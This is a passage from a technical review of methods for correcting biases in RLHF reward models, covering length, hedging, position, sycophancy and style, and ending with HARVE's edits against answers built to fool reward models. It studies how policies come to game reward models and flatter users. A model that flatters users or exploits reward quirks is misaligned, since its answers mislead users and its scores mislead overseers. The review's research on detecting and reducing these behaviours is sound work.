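Overall accuracy hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues read the more even figures as a sign that the model has dropped a shortcut. That is plausible, especially for Gemma, which had done worse than chance when raters preferred the shorter response. But it isn't obvious that the figures should be even. If raters like length for its own sake, they will choose a short answer only when it is clearly better, so a good judge of quality should agree with them more often in those cases. If they like long answers for the detail, part of the 7 to 12 point drop where they preferred the longer response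 may come from the model giving less credit for detail.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility, noting that people often prefer thorough answers and sometimes ask for them. In their tests, the benefits outweighed any such loss. With GPT-4 as the judge and best-of-8 selection, the length-adjusted win rate against the starting model rose from 68.3% to 72.6% for Qwen and from 62.9% to 66.7% for Gemma.

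### Letting the prompt decide how much length counts

How long an answer should be depends on the question. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, contrast a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old, where people tend to want a fuller answer, with a question about what makes garlic spicy. Their method, ALBM, keeps the length head and adds a third head that reads only the prompt:

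r(x, y) = q(x, y) + p(x)·ℓ(x, y).

q is the quality score, ℓ is the length score, and p(x) sets how much length should count for this prompt. Training pushes q's correlation with length towards zero and ℓ's correlation with length upwards. It also pushes the weight vectors of the heads that produce q and ℓ towards being perpendicular.

Bu and colleagues compared ALBM with ODIN and with the length-balanced training data that Singhal and colleagues had tried. They used WebGPT and a 7-billion-parameter model, and divided the test set into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" pairs.

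| Method | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors, length-sensitive | Errors, length-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balanced data and ODIN more than doubled the errors on length-sensitive pairs. Bu and colleagues call this overcorrection. ALBM was the only method that improved overall accuracy. GPT-4o preferred answers from the policy trained with ALBM in 37% of comparisons and answers from the policy trained with the ordinary reward model in 28%. For ODIN, the figures were 28% and 31%.

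Bu and colleagues, however, sorted the pairs into the two groups by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, not by judging what the question called for. "Length-sensitive" therefore seems to mean that the rater chose the longer answer, which could be good judgment or a quirk. The prompt head learns from the same choices, so if raters overvalue length on legal questions, ALBM will learn to give length extra weight there. It can recover legitimate credit for detail that ODIN removes, but it also recovers some of the quirk.

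Results for these methods also vary a lot with the data. ODIN lost more than 4 points of accuracy on WebGPT but none in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. The low correlations between score and length don't hold on all data either. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compared several corrections, including ALBM, on RM-Bench. The lowest correlation, from the paper's own method, was still 0.468.

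### Penalising dependence on a named feature

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang and colleagues pursue counterfactual invariance by training scores to be independent of a feature, which can be anything that a researcher can name and measure. They sort the training responses into bins, such as ranges of length, and penalise differences between the distributions of scores in different bins:

loss = L_BT + λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′).

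P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m, the sum runs over pairs of bins, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero when two distributions are identical, so the penalty covers differences in spread and shape as well as in the average. In the unconditional version, each bin contains both chosen and rejected responses. The conditional version compares chosen responses only with other chosen responses, and rejected responses only with other rejected ones.

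To plant a sycophantic bias, Wang and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response with 80% probability and to the rejected response with 20% probability. They then trained policies with PPO and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. This is good evidence that the penalty weakened the reward for the phrase. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, because the user in these prompts was always right.

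The conditional version did not always outperform the unconditional one. In a test that trained a sentiment classifier on film reviews, with a planted link between positive reviews and particular topics, the conditional version lowered accuracy on reviews that mentioned acting from 71.8% to 60.6%, while the unconditional version raised it to 86.2%. The unconditional version also reduced discrimination more. It cut the average effect of race, gender and age on the policy's decisions from 0.121 to 0.058, compared with 0.084 for the conditional version.

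Which version is right depends on why the feature correlates with the raters' choices, which can't be determined from the choices alone. If longer answers are more complete, the unconditional version removes credit they deserve. If raters reward length itself, a short answer has to be better in other ways to be chosen. Among chosen responses, the short ones should then score higher, and the conditional version would wrongly remove that difference. Wang and colleagues call the result a causal reward model, but it is causal only if the developer's assumptions about the raters are correct.

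### Splitting the hidden state without naming the quirk

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid relying on a named feature. Their CausalRM maps the final hidden state to two shorter vectors, a "causal" part with 128 entries and a "non-causal" part with 512. The reward head takes only the causal part as input.

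Several training terms are meant to separate the causal and non-causal parts of the hidden state. The preference loss trains the causal part to predict raters' choices. A second head is trained to predict the same choices from the non-causal part, while the network is trained to make that head fail. A decoder must rebuild the original hidden state from both parts, which stops the network from discarding information. Two other penalties limit how much information each part carries.

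None of these terms distinguishes quality from a rater quirk, so "causal" in this design means useful for predicting the labels. If raters favour long answers, length helps predict their choices. The second head could then use any trace of length in the non-causal part, so training would push length out of that part. Only the limit on information works against keeping length in the causal part.

Yang and colleagues prove that the true causal factors can be recovered, up to a reversible re-encoding. The proof assumes that the data come from environments that differ only in how the spurious features behave, and that the learned causal part has the same distribution in all of them. The training loss has no term that enforces the second assumption, so the theorem doesn't show that the trained model has found those factors.

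The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. Yang and colleagues edited only the final answers of solutions to mathematics problems. Changing a correct answer to a wrong one lowered CausalRM's score in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for an ordinary reward model. Changing a wrong answer to a correct one raised the score in 86.6% of cases, compared with 63.7%. These edits isolate correctness unusually well for counterfactual rewrites, and they show that the score responds to it.

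The study also measured how much the average score of the preferred solutions varied with length. The preferred solutions were the correct ones, so this measure is close to the target that Fein and colleagues set. The standard deviation across length ranges was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN. But the labels recorded correctness rather than a rater's preference, so they contained no rater quirks for the models to learn.

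A test on dialogue did include an artificial quirk. Yang and colleagues put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair has the phrase, it is the chosen one 94% of the time, so training strongly favors a reward model that relies on it. They then added the phrase at random to test responses. The ordinary reward model agreed with the raters 59.2% of the time and CausalRM 70.6%. ODIN and the MMD penalty reached 66.7% and 67.1%, even though they had the advantage of having the feature to remove specified in advance.

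It isn't clear why the phrase affects CausalRM so little. Removing the limit on information in the causal part, the most obvious explanation, lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points. Removing the second head lowered it by 3.3 points, and removing the limits on both parts brought it down to 46.0%, worse than guessing. The split evidently helps, but it is still an assumption that each part contains what its name suggests. Training a probe to find the phrase in each part would test this more directly.

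### Fixing the signs of the weights

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, avoid unlabelled parts by building the score from behaviours with names. They started from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, a long document about how the models should behave. A language model turned it into 329 rubric items, each with its own scoring scale, and the experiments used 89 of them. A language model grades each response on every item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the grades:

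r(x, y) = Σ βᵢφᵢ(x, y),

where φᵢ is the grade on item i and βᵢ is its weight.

The raters in this study were also language models. Gaebler and colleagues gave each of three models the full constitution, had it rank candidate responses, and fitted the weights to its rankings. For Gemma 3 12B, the weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. It was close to zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. A positive weight could partly reflect chance, or another item that tends to accompany sycophancy, because the 89 items overlap and there were only 800 rankings per model. Still, a developer can see this incentive by reading a list of weights, whereas in an ordinary reward model it would be hidden in the network.

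That works only if the item measures what it is named for. An early version of the sycophancy item checked for praise, which is often deserved. In the final version, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new response, and checks whether the model's judgment has changed.

One remedy is to refit the weights with their signs fixed, so that desirable behaviours can't have negative weights and undesirable ones can't have positive weights. The rankings then determine only the size of each weight. This stops the score from rewarding sycophancy directly, but the weight on sycophancy may end up at zero, in which case the score doesn't discourage it either.

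Gaebler and colleagues therefore also tested an explicit penalty. It applies to sycophancy and, to guard against overcorrection, to contradicting users in order to seem independent. They used the penalised score to pick the best candidate response to each prompt, then fine-tuned the three language models on those responses. They tested each model by having it rate the same text after the user said they liked it and after the user said they disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings, even for kinds of text absent from the training data. Some difference remained, which Gaebler and colleagues attribute partly to grading errors. Repeating the analysis with fixed signs gave similar results.

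A rubric can also block a quirk if none of its items can capture it. For example, one item records whether a response treats people differently because of their gender, but not which gender benefits. Gaebler and colleagues changed the labels in hiring examples to favour stereotypical recommendations, such as steering women towards jobs held mostly by women. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the policies. Policies trained with the rubric hardly changed, even when the signs of the item weights were unconstrained.

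The protection extends only to behaviours that the rubric covers, and quirks in the grader can still affect the grades. Grading also takes a lot of computation. The Gemma experiments alone needed about 2.35 million separate item grades, whereas an ordinary reward model processes each response once. The policies learned from a fixed pool of candidate responses, so they could not search for new ones that exploit the grader.

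## Removing a bias direction from the hidden state

A developer can also correct a reward model by removing the direction in its hidden state that carries a quirk. Fein and colleagues do this using a few hundred contrasting responses, without retraining the model. Their edit doesn't need a formula for how the score depends on the quirk, and it can target properties that are hard to count, such as hedging. They tested it on five reward models and divided biases into simple ones, which the edit can largely fix, and complex ones, which are harder to fix this way.

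### How the edit works

For hedging, the steps are:

1. Write two responses to each question that differ only in hedging. One says "The answer is 12", and the other says "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12".
2. Save the reward model's final hidden state h for each response.
3. Subtract the direct responses' average hidden state from the hedged ones', and scale the result to length 1. This is the difference-of-means direction, p.
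4. For every new response, replace h with

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

and let the reward head score h′.

With α = 1, the edit is null-space projection, which removes all of h's component along p. A smaller α removes part of the component, and a larger one reverses it. To remove several directions, Fein and colleagues first make them perpendicular with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from each direction whatever it shares with the earlier ones. Without this step, the edit would subtract the shared part more than once.

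If the reward head is linear, editing the hidden state is the same as editing the head's weights:

w·h′ = w·h − α(p·h)(w·p) = (w − α(w·p)p)·h.

A developer can therefore compute w′ = w − α(w·p)p once and use it from then on. The edit leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so it can help only if a different weighting of the same hidden state would give a better score.

When α = 1, w′·p is zero. Since p points from one group's average hidden state to the other's, the edited model must give both groups the same average score on the examples used to compute p, whatever p represents. Experiments are needed to determine whether the average scores also match on new responses, and whether equal average scores are the right goal.

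### When the direction is impure

Suppose the hidden state has two axes, correctness and verbosity, and the reward head has weights w = (1, 0.5). A long wrong answer at (0, 3) scores 1.5 and beats a short correct one at (1, 0), which scores 1. Removing the pure verbosity direction, p = (0, 1), changes the weights to (1, 0), so the correct answer now ranks higher.

Now suppose that the long examples used to find p were also correct 75 percentage points more often, and averaged one unit more verbosity. The difference of means is then (0.75, 1), which scales to the unit vector p = (0.6, 0.8). Since w·p = 1, the new weights are (1, 0.5) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.3).

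| Response | Hidden state | Original score | After removing (0, 1) | After removing (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Long, correct | (1, 3) | 2.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Short, wrong | (0, 0) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Long, wrong | (0, 3) | 1.5 | 0.0 | −0.9 |

After the impure edit, a short wrong answer scores higher than a long correct one. Fixing this requires better examples. A different projection wouldn't help, because with only two axes, any head that gives these two groups the same average score must have weights proportional to (4, −3).

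Fein and colleagues build their length direction from pairs of solutions to school maths problems in the GSM8K dataset. Both solutions in each pair are correct, so the direction should not reflect a difference in correctness. However, the longer solution is a language model's rewrite of the shorter one, so the direction may also include other effects of rewriting. *RATE* addresses this problem by rewriting twice.

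### Earlier work on concept erasure

Null-space projection comes from research on removing information such as gender from the vectors that represent text. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the property, removes the direction it uses, and repeats the process on what remains. On word embeddings, 35 rounds lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender bias from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. The remaining information would be a problem if more layers followed, but a linear reward head can't use information that only a nonlinear network can extract.

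*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection removing the difference of means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the rest of the space less. *LEACE* (2023) explains why by proving that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, as measured by the usual training losses, if and only if every group has the same average vector.

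*LEACE* also derives the smallest edit that achieves this. Let δ be the difference of means before scaling, μ the average hidden state and Σ the covariance matrix of the hidden states, assumed here to be invertible. For two groups, the edit is

h′ = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] δ.

Another method moves h along the same direction as the simpler projection, but uses the correlations between hidden-state entries to set the distance. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that the simpler projection is the special case where the entries have mean zero, equal variance and no correlation. Real hidden states rarely meet these conditions, so the simpler projection usually changes them more than necessary. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds a constraint that preserves the hidden state's covariance with a second label, which could be correctness for a reward model. Fein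 and colleagues use the simpler projection and don't compare it with these alternatives.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank one group above the other when their means are equal. Suppose nine in ten hedged answers outscore their direct versions by 1 point and the tenth scores 9 points lower. The average difference is zero, but the hedged version wins 90% of comparisons, and best-of-N depends on those comparisons.

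The direction can also include other features when the property is easy to detect. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a trained classifier may use features of the main task even if the property's own features would give it perfect accuracy. Projecting out that classifier's direction can then make an unbiased model biased. In the two-axis example, a head with weights (1, 0) ignores verbosity, but removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) changes its weights to (0.64, −0.48), which penalise verbosity.

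Their proof is about trained classifiers, whereas a difference of means picks up another feature only when that feature also differs on average between the groups. The difference of means also works fairly well with imprecise labels. The research group EleutherAI proves in a blog post that it has a positive dot product with the weights of any linear predictor that does better than a constant guess on those labels. So if the labels only approximate the concept a model uses, the direction should still overlap with that concept. However, the overlap could be small, and the proof doesn't rule out that the direction also overlaps with useful signals.

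### Length

Fein and colleagues tested three reward models from the Skywork-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa. For each GSM8K problem, the models compared a wrong solution with a correct one, which was either concise or verbose. Wrong solutions averaged 184 words, concise correct ones 171, and verbose correct ones 477. The table shows how often each model scored the correct solution higher.

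| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa favoured length so strongly that it looked accurate whenever the correct solution was the long one. The edit removed that advantage and left it unable to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones on these problems. The four newer models favoured shorter solutions, probably because their developers had curated the training data to discourage a preference for length. The edit recovered most of the lost accuracy in three of them, but its effect on Skywork Llama was too small to be statistically significant.

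On RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, removing the same direction lowered the rank correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 for the AllenAI model. Fein and colleagues expected a rise in models that penalise verbosity, but the AllenAI model's correlation was already positive. A model can therefore penalise wordy maths solutions and still give longer responses higher scores elsewhere. If the positive correlation partly reflects a real preference for length on other prompts, removing a direction learned from maths would strengthen that preference.

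### Hedging

The newer models heavily penalised hedging, even when the answer was wrong and some doubt was appropriate. On four sets of questions, hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with losses ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. After the bias direction was removed, the change in accuracy ranged from a 1.8-point loss to a 3.6-point gain.

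Removing the nearly constant penalty on hedging also revealed a smaller signal that depended on whether the model knew the answer. This pattern is sensible, since an ideal reward model would prefer a direct answer when it is correct and a hedged one when it is wrong. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Skywork Llama originally preferred the direct version of the correct answer 99.7% of the time on questions it could answer and 98.6% of the time on questions it got wrong. After the edit, these figures were 65.4% and 33.7%. The edit worked less well in some cases, such as GSM8K questions that Skywork Qwen 8B got wrong, where the model still preferred the direct version 60.8% of the time.

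In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction shrank the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 points to 5.2. Hedging alone is unlikely to account for three-quarters of that gap, so the direction probably contains something broader, such as general confidence or polish. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the Skywork models, which suggests that the rest of the hidden state mostly supports the same rankings.

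Fein and colleagues see the narrower gaps as a sign that the edit removed spurious correlations, and they may be partly right. But shrinking every score difference by a factor of four also has the same effect on the optimal policy as quadrupling β, so a developer would have to adjust β after the edit.

### Stated confidence

Another test added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to the correct answer and recorded which version scored highest. A well-calibrated reward model should prefer high confidence more often on questions it can answer itself. The table gives the rank correlation between the model's preference for high confidence and its ability to answer the question, at different strengths of the edit, which removed one direction for each confidence level.

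| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for both Qwen models but badly damaged the two Llama models, whose preference for high confidence was already better calibrated. At α = 1.5, calibration nearly disappeared in every model that had any. Removal multiplies the weight along each removed direction by (1 − α), so at 1.5 a preference for high confidence becomes a preference half as strong for low confidence, and a model that nearly always prefers the same label can't be well calibrated.

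The right strength therefore depends on the reward model, and a developer would need questions with known answers to find it. They would also need a separate set of questions to measure the improvement, because the setting that scores best on the first set will look better there than it really is.

### Position

Reward models can have a position bias even though they score one response at a time, because the prompt may list the possible answers. Fein and colleagues moved the correct answer between positions A and D and measured how much accuracy varied. On GSM8K, the standard deviation across positions was 27.7 points for DeBERTa, and removing the bias direction reduced it to 4.3. The changes were much smaller for the AllenAI model (10.8 to 7.9), the smallest Skywork model (17.2 to 16.0), and Skywork Llama (7.6 to 7.7).

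When the options appeared in a sentence instead, Skywork Llama's accuracy on GSM8K differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. The edit reduced this gap only to 19.1 points. Fein and colleagues still count position bias as simple, which seems doubtful for every model except DeBERTa.

### General accuracy and best-of-N

Removing the directions for length, hedging, position and stated confidence together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. A statistical test ruled out a loss of 5 points or more. Fein and colleagues chose that margin because about 5 points separated the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard, so a loss under 5 points could still move the top model down several places. Among the newer models, AllenAI's lost the most accuracy, falling from 79.8% to 77.9%.

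They also tested the length edit in best-of-N selection, with 64 responses to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. They computed new directions from other AlpacaEval prompts by comparing the two longest of 64 responses with the two shortest. Across the five models, the mean absolute correlation between length and score among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. With Huang and colleagues' score calibration, which targets the correlation across all prompts, it was 0.12.

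A judge that adjusts for length preferred the edited model's selections for four of the five reward models, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%. For the AllenAI model, the win rate was 46.2%. This model had slightly favoured shorter responses, and some of those may have been better. The AlpacaEval directions are also more likely to be impure than the GSM8K one, because the comparison doesn't hold quality fixed.

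On GSM8K, best-of-64 accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of that gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by 0.2 points or less, although the edit had reduced their already small length correlations.

### Agreement with the user

To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's question. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models preferred it between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise answer. The researchers found the direction to remove by comparing responses that agreed with the suggestion with responses that disagreed.

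The table shows how often the models followed suggestions, as simple averages over four sets of questions. The first two columns cover wrong suggestions on questions the model could answer correctly without a suggestion, and the last two cover correct suggestions on questions it got wrong without one.

| Reward model | Wrong suggestion, before | Wrong suggestion, after | Correct suggestion, before | Correct suggestion, after |
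|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% | 64.4% | 43.5% | 29.0% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 45.6% | 34.8% | 47.3% | 25.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 25.8% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 51.9% | 50.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 29.3% | 24.5% | 39.2% | 26.5% |

On average, agreement with wrong suggestions fell by about 6 points, while agreement with correct ones fell by 24. On GSM8K, the AllenAI model's rate of following wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement shares a direction with useful signals, which makes it a complex bias.

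But even a perfect edit of this kind would lose some of that agreement. If a reward model gets a question wrong on its own but prefers the right answer because the user suggested it, making it ignore suggestions removes that benefit. A developer who wants to keep the benefit needs a model that weighs suggestions by their credibility, and the comparison of agreement with disagreement isn't designed to produce one.

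The small fall in agreement with wrong suggestions is stronger evidence that the edit failed. The model already preferred the right answers without suggestions, so it would never agree with the wrong ones if it ignored suggestions. The suggestion may affect earlier layers, so that h already represents the wrong answer as more correct. Removing a separate agreement direction from h wouldn't undo that.

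### Models' writing styles

The other bias that Fein and colleagues call complex is a preference for text that resembles the writing of particular language models. They measured how typical a response is of a model by taking the log-probability per byte that the model assigns to it and subtracting the median for nine other models. Without the subtraction, the measure would mostly reflect how predictable the text is in general.

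Across 4,800 responses, the average correlation between this measure and the reward was only 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. This may be because their training data included many Qwen responses, or because text typical of Qwen was better written, since the study doesn't hold quality fixed. A preference for the reward model's own base can't explain it, since three of the five are built on Llama or DeBERTa. Fein and colleagues argue that a simple linear edit can't remove this bias, but they don't report trying one.

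### Does a failed edit mean the bias is complex?

Fein and colleagues define the two kinds of bias by whether a simple linear correction works on them. A bias therefore counts as complex if the edit fails, but this definition doesn't explain why it failed. The bias could be mixed with useful signals throughout the hidden state, or the direction could have come from the wrong comparison.

To get evidence that doesn't depend on the edits, they ran INLP on the final hidden states, using logistic regressions to separate two groups of responses. The table gives the range of AUCs (0.5 is chance) across the five reward models for the first two classifiers.

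| Bias | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| Position | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.51 to 0.54 |
| Hedging | 0.81 to 1.00 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Agreement with wrong or correct suggestions | 0.49 to 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.53 |
| Writing style | 0.66 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.62 |

By this test, writing style looks much like the simple biases. It was about as easy to detect as position in some models, and removing one direction lowered its AUC to about 0.54 in four of the five models. Length, supposedly a simple bias, was the easiest to detect after removal, with an AUC of 0.77 in the smallest Skywork model.

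The second classifier's AUC also can't show how many directions a bias occupies. According to *LEACE*, removing one direction, the difference of means, is always enough to stop linear classifiers from beating a constant guess on the data used to compute that difference. Logistic regression generally finds a different direction, so what remains after removing the one it finds depends partly on how the researcher trained the classifier.

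Another problem is that the agreement row tests a different comparison from the edit. The edit removed the difference between agreeing and disagreeing, but the row measures how well classifiers separate agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with correct ones. Their poor results suggest that the final hidden state has no clear direction for unjustified agreement that works across questions. This is the best evidence that the bias is hard to remove from that state. But a reward model only has to compare answers to the same question, and it could do that well without such a direction. AUCs as low as 0.38 also suggest that some of these estimates are unstable.

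Research on language models suggests that the choice of layer matters. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, computed difference-of-means directions for agreement with true and false claims in Qwen3 30B. The two directions were almost identical in the early layers (cosine 0.99) but nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (cosine 0.07). In the middle layers, they separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUC above 0.97. They became more alike again from layer 30 onwards, which could be why editing the final hidden state works poorly.

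Steering this model along the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 points on average and every other measured behaviour by at most about 1 point. However, these tests use language models answering simple questions whose answers they know. The two kinds of agreement differ only in whether the user is right, so the directions may mostly represent truth. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) looks for sycophancy in individual attention heads as well as whole layers, another option that editing only the final state leaves out.

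Linear methods have also reduced sycophancy in reward models. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe on a reward model's activations and subtracted a multiple of its output S from the score:

R′ = R − λS.

If the probe reads the final hidden state and has weights u, subtracting its output, scaled by λ, from the reward changes the reward head from w to w − λu. Projection can only move w until it is perpendicular to the chosen direction, whereas the developer can make this penalty as strong as they like. A test on 300 poems measured how much more positive the feedback was when users said they liked the poem than when they said they disliked it. Using the original score to choose from more responses, up to 32, widened this gap, while using the penalised score narrowed it. The test doesn't show whether deserved praise also became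 rarer, and flattery about a poem may be easier to isolate than agreement with a factual claim.

The choice of direction can determine whether an edit works. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edited reward heads using two directions for each attribute, one from a sparse encoder's decoder and one from the covariance between the hidden state and the attribute. On three tests of bias, the decoder directions raised accuracy by about half a point, while the covariance directions raised it by 6 to 16 points. Someone who had tried only the decoder directions might have concluded that the biases were complex.

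A better test of complexity would consider every linear head, since each edit to the final hidden state is equivalent to choosing a different w. A researcher could freeze the network and train a new head to prefer correct answers whether the user suggests a right answer, a wrong one or none. If the new head worked on new questions, the bias would be linearly correctable, and the original edit would have failed because of the direction it removed. If even the best head still favored wrong answers that the user had suggested, the correction would have to happen earlier in the network. Fein and colleagues' results don't show which is true for agreement with the user, and they haven't yet tried the simple edit on writing style.

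## Editing the reward head and single neurons

Two methods from 2026, HARVE and BiasReducer, try to find better directions to remove from the reward head than a plain difference of means gives. A third, CIRM, leaves the head unchanged and holds individual neurons at fixed values.

### HARVE: directions from the pairs that fool the model

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, work with pairs made of a good answer and a hacked one, which has a flaw that a reward model may overlook or even reward. Their edit takes four steps:

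1. For each kind of flaw, score the training pairs and keep only the fooled pairs, where the reward model prefers the hacked answer.
2. Compute the difference-of-means direction from the good answers to the hacked ones, using only the fooled pairs.
3. Do this for the three or four kinds of flaw that the model handles worst, and compute the matrix P that projects onto the subspace these directions span.
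4. Replace the reward head's weights w with w′ = w − αPw, where α sets the strength.

The filter in step 1 matters because a reward model may score most examples of a flaw correctly. InternLM2 20B scored the answer padded with legal jargon higher in only 3 of 20 training pairs. The average direction over all 20 pairs had a cosine of −0.50 with w, so removing it would have weakened the model's penalty for the padding. The average direction over the three pairs it scored wrongly had a cosine of +0.32.

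Across all models and flaws, the filter raised the average cosine from −0.05 to +0.24. The positive sign is guaranteed by how the pairs are chosen. A pair counts as fooled when the difference between its hidden states has a positive dot product with w, so the average of such differences must have one too, even if the pairs have nothing else in common. The positive sign therefore doesn't support Liu and colleagues' interpretation that fooled pairs isolate what the model wrongly rewards. The directions may also mostly reflect the particular questions in those pairs, since the 31 directions rest on about nine fooled pairs each, and four of them on only three.

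### RewardHackBench and hedge stripping

The training pairs come from RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs in 13 categories that Liu and colleagues released with the method. Of these, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to add one flaw, such as a made-up court case or a missing part of a legal test, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The rewritten answers are only about 1% longer on average, so length bias can't explain much of a reward model's preference for them. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, where the worse answer is either off topic or polished but flawed.

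In the hedge-stripping category, the hacked answer drops words such as "likely" and "generally" and presents a legal conclusion as certain. Eight reward models preferred the properly qualified answer 60% of the time on average, ranging from 77% for InternLM2 20B to 21% for GRM Llama 3B. Fein and colleagues had already measured a penalty on hedging, but in this test the hedge is part of the correct answer. However, the good answer is always the more hedged one, so a model that rewarded hedging indiscriminately would score 100%.

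### What the edit changes

The table gives the change in accuracy for each model, in percentage points. RM-Bench presents right and wrong answers in several styles. HARVE's tests use RM-Bench's Hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

| Reward model | α | Targeted categories | Other categories | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 1.25 | +32.3 | +4.4 | +5.1 |
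| InternLM2 1.8B | 1.10 | +20.0 | +1.2 | −0.1 |
| GRM Llama 3B | 1.25 | +36.4 | −0.4 | +3.6 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 3B | 1.25 | +17.3 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 2.50 | +22.4 | +4.2 | +20.7 |
| FsfairX 8B | 1.75 | +29.5 | +0.9 | +3.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 1.10 | +18.5 | −1.6 | +6.5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1.60 | +15.2 | −1.9 | +1.1 |
| Average | | +24.0 | +1.0 | +5.3 |

Liu and colleagues report average gains of 21.1 points on the targeted categories and 2.4 on RM-Bench, which doesn't match their results table. They also write that accuracy on the other categories rose for every model, but it fell slightly for three. RM-Mistral accounts for about half of the total gain on RM-Bench, and some losses aren't visible in the averages. Code accuracy fell from 44.2% to 37.1% for the smallest Skywork model, and maths accuracy fell from 36.2% to 28.9% for GRM Llama 3B. Liu and colleagues also took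 RM-Bench into account when choosing α, so it isn't a fully independent test.

α was chosen separately for each model and was always above 1, which reverses the weight along the removed directions. A change along one of them that used to raise the reward by 4 points lowers it by 1 point at α = 1.25 and by 6 points at α = 2.5. A developer would want to penalize made-up court cases, but penalizing confident wording is harder to defend because such wording is appropriate when the law is clear. In a separate analysis, removing the directions, apparently without reversing them, gained 16.7 points on the targeted categories, so perhaps 7 of the 24 points come from the reversal.

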